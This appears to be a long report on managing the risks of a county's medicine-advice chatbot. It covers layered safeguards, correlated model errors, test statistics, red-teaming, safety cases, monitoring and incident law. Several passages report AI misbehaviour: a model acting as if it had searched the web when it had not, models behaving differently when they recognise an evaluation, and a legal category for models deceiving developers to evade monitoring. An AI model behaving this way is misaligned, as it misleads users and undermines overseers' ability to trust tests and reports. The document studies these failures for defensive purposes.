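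Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice may not always help. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw the AI's advice after making their own judgement. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it beforehand, because those who saw it afterwards rarely changed their minds. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer trial in which doctors using AI in either order did better than those using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. For the county, the main benefit of the nurse's extra step is that she opens the right leaflet.

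False alarms reduce reviewers' trust in an AI. Kim, Rowell and colleagues had 50 US pharmacists check whether pills matched prescriptions, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. When the AI wrongly rejected a correct pill, trust fell most if it had interrupted a pharmacist who had already made the right decision. The study didn't measure dispensing errors, but pharmacists who stop trusting an alarm may dismiss a real one. Doshi and colleagues recommend asking for confirmation only when a decision could lead to an actual loss.

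Warnings can help if they point to particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each answer. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

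These trials provide little evidence about the effect of authority, because participants were free to reject the advice. At work, a nurse may hesitate to overrule a system her manager paid for. The county's rules let a nurse reject any reply without giving a reason, and let the pharmacist stop the weekly leaflet copy without asking anyone. Reviewers in most of these experiments also saw far more errors than the county's staff will. A pharmacist who has approved 500 harmless leaflet changes may miss the next bad one, so the county occasionally plants a false change to see whether she catches it.

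### Three checks that each catch 90%

Three other language models generated the traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' trial, so it could help only when they hadn't made the same mistake as ChatGPT. Likewise, in any stack of safeguards, one layer can catch another's failure only if it doesn't fail in the same way.

Suppose three checks each catch 90% of wrong replies. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 0.1% of wrong replies get through. If the second and third checks each catch only half of what the previous check missed, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, so 2.5% get through, which is 25 times as many. Without any checks, the county's chatbot would wrongly approve about 40 dangerous pairs of drugs a year. The three checks would reduce that to about one every 25 years in the first case and one a year in the second. The extra checks are still worth having in the second case, because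 the first check alone would let through about four a year.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers. If they miss shares *p* and *q* of the errors, and their misses have correlation *r*, both miss

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% times *r*, the correlation between their misses. In one set of tests on 15 models, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. With those values, both checkers would miss 4.2% of errors if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different ones. Choosing a checker from another family therefore helps a little, but the result is still well above the 1% a planner would get by assuming independence. A second method in the same study showed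 no reduction in shared errors from mixing families.

Other studies agree that language models tend to make the same mistakes:

- On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found. More accurate models shared more errors.
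- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones. By the researchers' estimate, no panel of the models available then could exceed about 2.6.
- On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)).

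The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is right that several layers of safeguards can offer much stronger protection than one technique, but the layers have to be of different kinds. A model, a database and a nurse with the box label in front of her will probably fail for different reasons. Even ordinary software checks can share a weakness. The county's database check and its list of required warnings both look drugs up by name, so the misspelling "ibuprofin" could get past both. The resident therefore has to confirm each drug from a list on the page before either check runs. A spending cut may also weaken several safeguards in the same month.

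### When safeguards get in each other's way

The county has a filter that blocks messages unrelated to medicines or health. A resident who types "i cant do this anymore" hasn't mentioned either. If the filter blocks whenever it is unsure, she gets a refusal and may leave. If it blocked 5% of the 300 conversations a year that involve suicidal plans, it would cut off 15 conversations. The county can avoid these refusals by checking for danger before the filter runs. It also puts the crisis numbers and the button for 988 on the refusal page, in case the danger check misses her message.

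A backup model may make more errors than the main one. NIOSH advises comparing a substitute's new risks with the original ones, which here are the risks of an outage. With one supplier, about ten conversations a year about dangerous drug pairs would happen during outages. If one resident in five takes both drugs when they get no answer, that is two people a year. If the backup wrongly approves 5% of such pairs and a database check catches 90% of those errors, it would mislead one person every 20 years. The backup is clearly better on these assumptions, provided the database check doesn't run on the servers that failed.

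Logs are a harder choice because staff need them to find threats and altered leaflets, but a leak could expose a resident to a violent former partner. Deleting logs immediately would protect her but leave an altered leaflet undetected. The county keeps transcripts for 30 days. By then, the pharmacist will probably have read one affected by an altered leaflet. The software removes names and addresses before storing ordinary transcripts. After 30 days, it keeps only the time of each conversation and the leaflet editions used, unless a supervisor has preserved the conversation for the police.

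For other conflicts, the county follows these steps:

1. Look for a change in order, timing or scope that removes the conflict, as with the filter.
2. If there is none, estimate the deaths and serious injuries under each option, including doing nothing.
3. Reject any option that raises one group's risk above the limit for individuals, even if the total falls.
4. If the estimates are too uncertain to separate the options, pick the one that is easier to reverse and set a date to review it.
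5. Record the harm that the chosen option may cause, and have someone outside the project sign the decision.

The third step guards against a weakness in the "globally at least equivalent" principle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes this principle as letting an organisation accept an added risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere. If the county compared only total risk, the principle would let it endanger a few frail residents to spare many healthy ones a smaller risk.

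### Dividing the work with suppliers

Safeguards can also fail because each party expects another to look after them. In the IBM interviews by Lee and colleagues, 15 of the 35 developers described limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their job. One team relied on a tool with a security weakness that the tool's makers didn't consider a priority, so the team had to find a workaround. Those teams shared an employer, whereas a county that rents a model from a large company has less influence over its supplier, so it sets out each party's duties in the contract.

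| Matter | Developer | County, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Model's behaviour | Trains it and discloses known weaknesses | Tests it on residents' questions |
| Changes | Offers dated versions and six months' notice of withdrawal | Repeats safety tests before switching |
| Dangerous users | States in writing who monitors traffic and who calls the police | Reads flagged conversations and applies its own rule |
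| Serious failures | Informs the county within a day | Runs the fallback and informs residents |

The contract with the firm that built the chat software needs similar terms, because the filter, the timer and the database check all run in that firm's code. The county still names one of its own staff as owner of every row in the register. If a measure depends on a supplier, the owner's job is to get evidence that it works and to have a substitute ready if it doesn't.

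### What each row must hold

- **Measure:** an action that someone else could check, such as "the page shows 988 before the model replies". "Improve crisis safety" is too vague.
- **Owner:** one person, with the authority to switch off the function.
- **Deadline:** a date that leaves time to fix a failed test before launch.
- **Proof:** a test and a pass mark, both set before anyone sees results.
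- **Trigger:** an observation that requires action, together with the action.
- **Residual risk:** what remains, in the same units as the original estimate, and who accepted it.

The overdose entry shows how to set a pass mark. By the estimates used to rank it, cutting bad replies from 10% to 1% would lower each person's risk of death to 1 in 10,000, which is the limit for the public. The county sets the pass mark at 0.5% bad replies, which gives a risk of 1 in 20,000, or 0.015 deaths a year.

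### The chatbot's plan

The county copies the four-part descriptions from its register and adds the columns below. "Before" and "after" refer to the two sides of the bow-tie. The table gives job titles where the plan names people. The residual risks are forecasts until the tests are done.

| Entry | Measures | Owner | Deadline | Proof | Trigger and action | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
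| Inappropriate use: overdose in a crisis | Before: no fatal amounts in any reply; direct questions and an offer of help. After: crisis numbers stay on screen; button for 988; supervisor calls 911 if the user has taken tablets and gives an address | Nurse-line manager | 8 weeks before launch | Bad replies in under 0.5% of crisis tests; 988 button works at all hours | One fatal amount in a reply, or a failed transfer: replace the model's crisis replies with fixed text | 0.015 deaths a year; some residents will close the page |
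| Attack: altered leaflet | Before: software deletes hidden text; pharmacist approves changes; database check and required warnings. After: restore the last good edition, post a correction, warn pharmacies and the hospital | Security officer | 6 weeks before launch | Staff or software catch at least 19 of 20 planted changes | An unexplained change or a sudden run of withdrawals: stop the weekly copy and inspect the store | No rate; likelihood judged to fall from 3 to 2; a plausible change could still pass |
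| Fault: wrong maximum dose | Before: resident picks product and strength; software calculates; no dose if unsure. After: prompt to compare with the box; poison control number | County pharmacist | 8 weeks before launch | Correct limit for every listed product; wrong answers fall from 0.5% to 0.05% | One wrong maximum in service: switch off dose answers | 0.01 serious injuries a year |
| Outage: frozen screen | Before: backup supplier; page checks for urgent messages before calling the model. After: ten-second timer, static page, on-call nurse | Website manager | 4 weeks before launch | Timer works in every drill; backup takes over within ten minutes | Three timeouts in five minutes: software shows the static page until the service passes its test questions | 0.004 deaths or brain injuries a year |
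| Malicious use: poisoning | Before: no lethal amounts or advice on hiding poison, whatever the reason given. After: emergency numbers; supervisor reads flagged messages within an hour and applies the police rule | Lead supervisor | 6 weeks before launch, after legal review | No such details in any test reply; night-time test alerts reach a supervisor within an hour | A stated intention to hurt someone: supervisor reviews it and calls the police if the rule is met | No rate; ordinary warnings still reveal which drugs are dangerous together |

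The outage estimate of 0.004 is based only on the backup cutting the hours without a working model from 44 to 6.4 a year, so a working timer should lower it further. The overdose entry would still have the largest estimated death toll. If the county has money left, it should pay for an evening nurse before a third supplier.

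## Testing the mitigations and deciding whether to launch

Every entry in the county's plan lists a test as proof, and each cause of harm needs its own kind of test.

| Cause | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A pharmacist marks replies to a large sample of residents' questions | Whether the page stays up |
| Outage | Staff cut off the main supplier without warning | Whether the backup model gives good advice |
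| Attack | Outside testers change their approach after each failure | Whether ordinary questions get correct answers |
| Malicious use | Testers play a poisoner and reword refused requests | Whether an honest husband still gets the warning |
| Inappropriate use | Ordinary residents act out a problem without help | Whether the chatbot copes with rare emergencies |

A chatbot that refused every question about warfarin would stop the tester posing as a poisoner, but it would also turn away every husband with a legitimate question. Because a change that fixes one problem can cause another, staff run all five tests on the finished version.

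The test for inappropriate use is the one a technical team is most likely to skip. In the trial of people using models for medical scenarios, the models did far better alone than when people typed the questions. The county recruits 200 residents, including some who take many medicines and some who read English poorly. It gives each a printed problem and a real medicine box, and records both what the chatbot wrote and what the resident would do next. It can't ethically recruit people in a suicidal crisis, so crisis workers write the test messages for that situation.

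### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a chatbot fails with probability *p* on each question, and the questions are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. For small *p*, this limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 questions without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces limits of this kind back to 1934.

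*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to published safety tests. A model that gives no harmful replies to one widely used set of 520 harmful prompts could still have a failure rate of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of a clean score. Kaur still sees some value in such tests, since 299 clean results are enough to check for failures as common as 1 in 100.

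To pass, the chatbot must give bad replies to fewer than 0.5% of crisis questions, and showing this takes 600 test replies with no failures. For wrong maximum doses, the threshold is 0.05%, which takes 6,000. One bad crisis reply in 600 raises the upper limit on the estimated failure rate to 0.8%, so the chatbot fails. Staff can't then keep adding questions until the estimate improves, because stopping at a lucky moment can make any system look safe. They fix the problem and start again with 600 new questions. To allow one failure, they have to decide beforehand and ask 950 questions.

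The pass mark for altered leaflets is weak, because staff who catch 19 of 20 planted changes could still be missing as many as 22% of such changes. Before testing starts, the county raises the mark to 60 planted changes with none missed, which supports a miss rate below 5%.

Small samples are a bigger problem when testing for outages. A fallback that fails 39% of the time could still pass six drills in a row. Software can test the ten-second timer thousands of times overnight, but the county can run only a few drills that wake the on-call nurse, so it varies the hour and the kind of failure from drill to drill.

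### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Test questions are seldom independent. If staff word each of 60 situations ten ways, a chatbot that fails on one wording will often fail on the others. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of wordings per situation and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.1, 600 questions provide as much information as about 316 independent ones. The county therefore writes 1,140 crisis messages, ten for each of 114 situations, to get the equivalent of 600 independent messages.

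A clean score also doesn't show how the system will handle questions unlike those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of hostile prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the hostile prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Most of the real messages were ordinary use, so the hostile prompts may still resemble real attacks. The county takes residents' wording for its own test questions from notes of calls to the old evening line.

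Marking 6,000 replies at a minute each would take the pharmacist 100 hours, so the county would like a language model to do it. Suppose the model catches 90% of wrong answers and flags 2% of correct ones. If 0.5% of answers are wrong, it flags 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 99.5% = 2.44%, almost five times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring both kinds of error on a sample marked by people, then correcting for them. Here the correction is (2.44% − 2%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.02), which gives the true rate of 0.5%. But when wrong answers are rare, a small error in the measured false-flag rate can greatly change the result. If the sample gave a rate of 2.4% instead of 2%, the corrected figure would be 0.05%, and a chatbot with ten times the permitted rate of wrong answers would seem to pass.

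The county works around this by having the pharmacist read every flagged reply (about 146) and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because AI checkers are poor at noticing when a reply leaves out a warning.

The information an AI marker sees can matter more than which model it is. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted single errors, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test, in correct records of AI agents handling patient data. Six AI markers judged 416 faulty versions and the correct originals. When they saw only the final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left it unchanged, and they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct versions. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it had received, false alarms fell to 6–8%. The only marker with medical training was also the only one to miss dangerous overdoses. Adding a rule-based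 checker with access to the full patient record raised detection to 97%, but the errors and the checker were designed for the same study, so that figure is probably too high.

The county also picks a marker from a different model family than the chatbot. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a marker from the same family may give high scores to errors that both models make.

The rule of three does not apply when an attacker chooses the input. As Kaur points out, a tester who sends a chatbot 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, so 3/100 is not a valid upper bound on its failure rate. The strength of a failed attack as evidence of safety depends on how well the team's results distinguish acceptable systems from unsafe ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure to break the chatbot is then nine times as likely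 if the chatbot is acceptable as if it is unsafe. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio falls to 1.5.

To check its testers, the county gives them a second copy of the chatbot with the leaflet safeguards switched off. If they can't mislead that copy, their failure to mislead the real one is little evidence that the safeguards work.

Suppliers' own figures need the same care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reports of zero or near-zero results. One report counted repeated attempts at a single task, and another counted challenges that each allowed 30 tries. Neither number measures how often the safeguards would fail against a new attacker. The time testers need to find a bypass is a less misleading measure. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security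 Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its testers needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The county records how many days its testers spent, what access they had and what they tried.

### How well tests predict real use

Few developers have published forecasts of how their models will behave after release and then checked them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in actual use.

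When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time on the same categories, barely better than chance. But replay underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no more accurate than assuming its rates would match the previous model's. A replay of one million conversations will also probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

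Some models can also tell that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, though it doesn't always. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned openly about being evaluated, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. In work cited by *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of the effect differed between models, so testers can't correct a good score by a fixed amount.

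More realistic tests help keep models from noticing that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 seldom recognised the replayed conversations as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) draws on the everyday coding work of AI Security Institute staff for its tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real traffic, but this misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so.

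Most of this evidence concerns deception and rule-breaking, so it is unclear whether a model would answer a question about ibuprofen differently in a test than in real use. It might well answer a suicidal message more carefully in a test. The county sends its test messages through the public page, in residents' own wording, and treats the results as predictions that real use could prove wrong.

### The safety case

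Test results still need an argument that connects them to a decision. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It begins with a claim that could turn out false. The county's claim about doses is that when an adult asks what the maximum dose of a listed product is, the page shows too high a figure in fewer than 1 in 2,000 cases. This is true only if four smaller claims are also true.

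| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The resident picks the right product and strength | Volunteers choose from the list with real boxes in front of them | Some residents no longer have the box |
| The table has the right limit for every product | Two people check each entry against its leaflet | A publisher may lower a limit later |
| The software blocks any higher figure | An automatic test of every product | The model may word a dose in a way the software doesn't recognise |
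| The model adds no other dose advice | 6,000 questions without a failure | Real questions may be messier |

Laying out the argument this way shows that the 6,000 questions support only one of the four claims. It also shows which changes would invalidate the case, such as a new model version or a service for children.

People who want to launch may write the document to persuade, so someone else should fill in the doubts in the last column. Safety engineers call these doubts defeaters. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers, several of which use language models to suggest defeaters, but it recommends leaving the judgement to qualified experts.

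England's health service requires safety cases for clinical software under two standards. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the software. A manufacturer's safety case can serve many hospitals, but each hospital has to write one for its own patients and staff. A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety, has to carry out the assessment. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that hospitals can demand the manufacturer's report. The international standard for medical devices, by contrast, lets manufacturers keep most of their risk files private. The county has no right to demand such a report, so it uses the contract to ask for the supplier's safety documents.

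NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* calls compliance with the clinical risk management standards mandatory. But its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says organisations are currently required by law only to "have regard to" them. Revised versions could use a newer power to compel compliance. The review also says the standards, last updated in 2018, don't deal adequately with AI. Its consultation closed in September 2026.

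Many hospitals don't follow the standards. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Those that answered were using 14,747 digital tools. Among the tools with data on safety cases, 70.1% had none on record and 17.3% had both safety cases. Without a safety case on record, nobody can check the reasoning for considering a tool safe, though the tool isn't necessarily dangerous. One cause of the missing safety cases is a shortage of staff. Organisations had the equivalent of 1.1 full-time safety officers on average, and EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports that many of them fit the work around other clinical duties.

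### Launch, limit, delay or refuse

The county launches if every entry meets its pass mark. It launches with limits if it can switch off the part that failed or close the service at the times when the service fails. It delays if the failed part is essential and staff know how to fix it. It refuses to launch if an entry stays above the individual risk limit and nobody has a remedy, or if an evening nurse would help residents as much with less danger.

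The invented results are mixed.

| Entry | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose in a crisis | No bad replies to 1,140 messages; the 988 button worked at all hours | Pass |
| Altered leaflet | Staff and software caught all 60 changes; testers misled the weakened copy in two days, but not the real one in ten | Pass |
| Wrong maximum dose | Correct limit for every product, but 7 of 200 volunteers picked the wrong strength | Fail |
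| Frozen screen | The timer always worked, but the backup took 14 minutes to take over one night | Fail |
| Poisoning | No lethal amounts in any reply, but one night alert took 90 minutes to reach a supervisor | Fail |

The county launches the chatbot with two limits. It switches off dose answers until a new product list, with photographs of the boxes, passes a test with different volunteers. The other two failures happened at night, so for three months the chatbot runs only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., when nurses are on the phones. This gives up much of the benefit, because residents most need the chatbot in the evening.

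The trial period also can't settle whether the chatbot reliably handles conversations about suicidal plans. At 200 conversations a day, the trial would produce about 18,000, of which perhaps 27 would involve such plans. Even if the chatbot handled all 27 well, its true failure rate with these residents could still be one in ten.

### Who signs for the remaining risk

The official who promised residents an evening service will be tempted to argue that 14 minutes is close enough to ten. That official gains if the chatbot launches on time, but a resident could be hurt if it goes wrong, and she and her family would live with the injury.

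There is still a case for letting the sponsor decide. The federal rules on high-impact AI, issued by the White House budget office (OMB) in April 2025, tell agencies to let trained officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risk, and encourage agencies to choose someone accountable for the programme's results. Such a person knows the service and will notice what residents lose if it never opens. A safety committee far removed from the service might refuse every launch, because people would blame it for injuries but not for withholding a service.

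The same rules require someone in the agency who took no part in development to review the impact assessment, and the person who signs for the risk has to see the reviewer's comments. Small, short pilots are exempt from these minimum practices. But a pilot can also kill someone, so the county keeps every safeguard in place during its three-month pilot.

The county requires two signatures to launch, one from the sponsor and one from the county health officer, a doctor who can refuse and whose budget doesn't depend on the project. Before they sign, a pharmacist from a neighbouring county reviews the safety case, and both receive her objections unedited. Neither can sign for a risk above the limit for individuals.

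The form lists each residual risk with the guesses used to estimate it. For the overdose entry, the tests indicate that fewer than 0.5% of replies are bad. If a bad reply causes a death in 1% of cases, that means at most 0.015 deaths a year. If it causes a death in 10% of cases, the maximum rises to 0.15 deaths a year and a 1 in 2,000 risk for each person in crisis, which is five times the limit. No test before launch can show which percentage is right, so the health officer accepts the risk for the three months only and has to sign again before the chatbot opens in the evening.

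## Monitoring, reporting incidents and revising the plan

The health officer has to sign again after three months, so by then staff need to know how the chatbot behaves with real residents. Staff look for early signs of problems so that they can find them before anyone is hurt.

| Cause | What staff watch | Sign that can come before an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Wrong answers in transcripts, and doses that the software blocks | The software blocks eight doses in a week instead of the usual two |
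| Outage | Response time to the test question sent every minute | Replies start after six seconds instead of two |
| Attack | Changes to leaflets, standing instructions and staff accounts | Someone logs in with a former contractor's password |
| Malicious use | Flagged messages | Someone keeps rewording a refused question about poison |
| Inappropriate use | Questions about emergencies, suicide or stopping a medicine | More residents ask the chatbot about chest pain |

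A blocked dose hurts nobody, but it means the model or the search failed and only the last safeguard worked. Safety engineers call this a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If chatbots follow a similar pattern, a county that studied only serious injuries would ignore nearly all of its incidents.

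A fall in blocked doses may mean that the model has improved or that the software that blocks doses has stopped working. Staff therefore test the software every week with a dose they know is wrong.

### Complaints that never arrive

So far, the county can learn of a bad answer only through the "unhelpful" button, the pharmacist's reading and people who call the nurses. Many AI companies may do no better. According to Wei and Heim, not all model developers have a channel for the public to report harm, and existing forms don't always seem to capture what happened.

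The county's new form records what the person typed, what the chatbot replied, what the person then did and what happened. Anyone can fill it in for themselves or a relative, without an account, and can do so by phone or on paper. The hospital, local pharmacies and the poison control centre also get a named contact, and the hospital agrees to ask patients with a bleed or an overdose whether they looked up advice first. US pesticide reporting similarly draws on farm workers, doctors, hospitals and poison control centres.

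Even so, few injuries will lead to a complaint. Suppose the chatbot's advice injures ten people in a year. Half of them suspect the advice, a fifth of those find the form, and half of those fill it in. Each injury then has a 5% chance of producing a complaint, and the county has a 60% chance of receiving none all year. A rise in complaints may only mean that pharmacies have put up a poster about the form. Staff follow up every complaint but estimate error rates from a random sample of transcripts.

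### When to suspend dose answers

Suppose dose answers have passed their new test and resumed. One wrong maximum dose switches them off again, as the plan requires, and so does any injury. The pharmacist also reads every conversation about doses, roughly 330 a month, and normally finds two lesser errors, such as telling someone to skip a late tablet that the leaflet says to take. The county needs to decide in advance how many lesser errors should stop the service.

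If the errors are independent and average two a month, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly *k* errors in a month is e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ *k*!. The chances of zero to five errors add up to 98.3%, so six or more would occur by chance in about 1.7% of months, or about once every five years.

| Errors in a month that trigger a stop | False alarms if the average is still two | Chance of a stop that month if the average has risen to six |
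|---|---|---|
| 4 | One every 7 months | 85% |
| 5 | One every 19 months | 71% |
| 6 | One every 5 years | 55% |
| 7 | One every 18 years | 39% |

The county suspends dose answers on the day of the sixth error in a month, without waiting for the month to end. Because this rule would miss a tripled error rate in 45% of months, the pharmacist starts looking for a cause after the fourth error.

When the county suspends answers, it also withholds correct ones. In a month with six errors, about 324 answers were right, or 54 for each wrong one. If the suspension lasts a week, about 77 people get a phone number instead of an answer, and some who ask at night will guess. But people who get no answer know to ask elsewhere, unlike those who get a wrong one. Staff who see false alarms also learn to explain away real ones. If the county applied the same rule to ten separate counts, it would have a false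 alarm about every six or seven months.

Staff keep dose answers turned off until they have fixed the cause and the chatbot has passed its tests again. If they can't find a cause, they test the chatbot with a new set of questions. A week without dose errors doesn't show that the problem is fixed, because the chatbot can't make them while the function is off.

### The first day of an incident

At nine one morning, a hospital doctor phones the county's contact about a patient who takes methotrexate for arthritis. Arthritis patients take it once a week because daily doses can kill them. The patient had asked the chatbot about a missed tablet and followed its advice to carry on with one a day. After five days, he has mouth ulcers and a fever.

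1. Staff protect the patient and anyone else at risk. They read the doctor the exact reply and confirm when he received it. Since the county can't contact other residents who may be following the same advice, the pharmacist puts a correction at the top of the page and phones local pharmacies and poison control.
2. The pharmacist contains the problem by switching off all dose answers, without needing anyone's permission. She leaves interaction warnings on, because a separate database checks them. If she found signs of an attack, she would close the whole chatbot.
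3. The security officer saves the records before anyone corrects anything. These include the conversation, the leaflets, the standing instructions, the model version and the logs. The software would otherwise delete the transcript after 30 days.
4. The nurse-line manager starts the fallback. Anyone who asks about a dose now sees the numbers for the nurse line and poison control, and an extra nurse comes in to answer calls.
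5. The health officer notifies the patient's family, the suppliers and any regulator that requires a report. The first message states what staff know and what they don't, because waiting for the cause could delay a warning to other deployers.
6. Staff look for the cause. They put the man's question to a test copy of the chatbot 20 times with the latest leaflet and 20 times with the previous edition. The wrong answer appears nine times with the latest leaflet and never with the old one. The publisher had merged its arthritis and cancer leaflets, and some cancer patients take the drug daily for short periods.
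7. The county changes the register. It files the event as a fault and adds "once a week" to the required warnings for methotrexate and for other weekly medicines, such as some osteoporosis tablets.

The pharmacist had approved the merged leaflet as one of 36 changes that week. Staff ask her why the change looked safe, but they don't punish her, because punishment might lead the next person who makes such a mistake to hide it.

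### What reopens the analysis

The UK government's toolkit warns that an AI system has no "final version" to validate against and suggests reassessing risks when the underlying model changes. The county reopens its analysis after any of five events.

| Event | Example | What staff redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier retires the dated version | All the safety tests, before switching |
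| New tool | The chatbot can book appointments | The control paths and the list of unsafe actions |
| New group of users | A school links to the page | The list of people at risk, and tests in children's wording |
| Supplier's change of policy | The supplier blocks all messages about overdoses | Crisis tests, and the agreement on who calls the police |
| Near miss | The software blocks a fatal dose | The bow-tie for that entry, to see what would have happened if the block had failed |

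The county may not know that a model has changed. Its software sends each question to a named model on the supplier's computers. If the name means "the latest version", the supplier can switch to a different model overnight and the county's software will keep running as usual. Using a name that specifies a dated version prevents that, but the supplier can still change the filter that screens messages, the instructions it adds to them or the servers that run the model. In 2025, a bug that sent some of Anthropic's requests to the wrong servers made answers worse, even though customers had changed nothing.

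The contract therefore requires notice of changes to filters and added instructions as well as to the model. Staff also compare each morning's 50 test answers with saved ones. If the answers change and nobody can explain why, staff treat the model as a new version and rerun the safety tests. If a year passes without any of the five events, the county still reviews the register.

### Who has to report an incident

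The main state laws on advanced AI don't require the county to report the methotrexate case to a state AI regulator.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. As California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

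- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, such as when a model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

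Developers have 15 days to report. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The county is not a frontier developer, and training a rented model further would not make it one unless the county itself used that much computing power. The methotrexate case fits none of the four kinds, so the model's developer wouldn't have to report it either.

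New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shares key definitions with California's law but allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced the unit in November. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the New York and California laws with Illinois's frontier AI law.

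Members of the public can report a critical safety incident in California through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Outsiders can't obtain the reports through a records request, because the legislature found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response. From January 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. New York also exempts its reports from public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A deployer is therefore unlikely to learn from either state exactly what went wrong with a model it rents.

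The EU's AI Act covers smaller incidents (the amended text is in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). One death, or serious harm to one person's health, counts as a serious incident if a high-risk system directly or indirectly caused it. Providers must report an incident as soon as they establish that the system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers can send an incomplete report first. Until they have told the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later finding about the cause.

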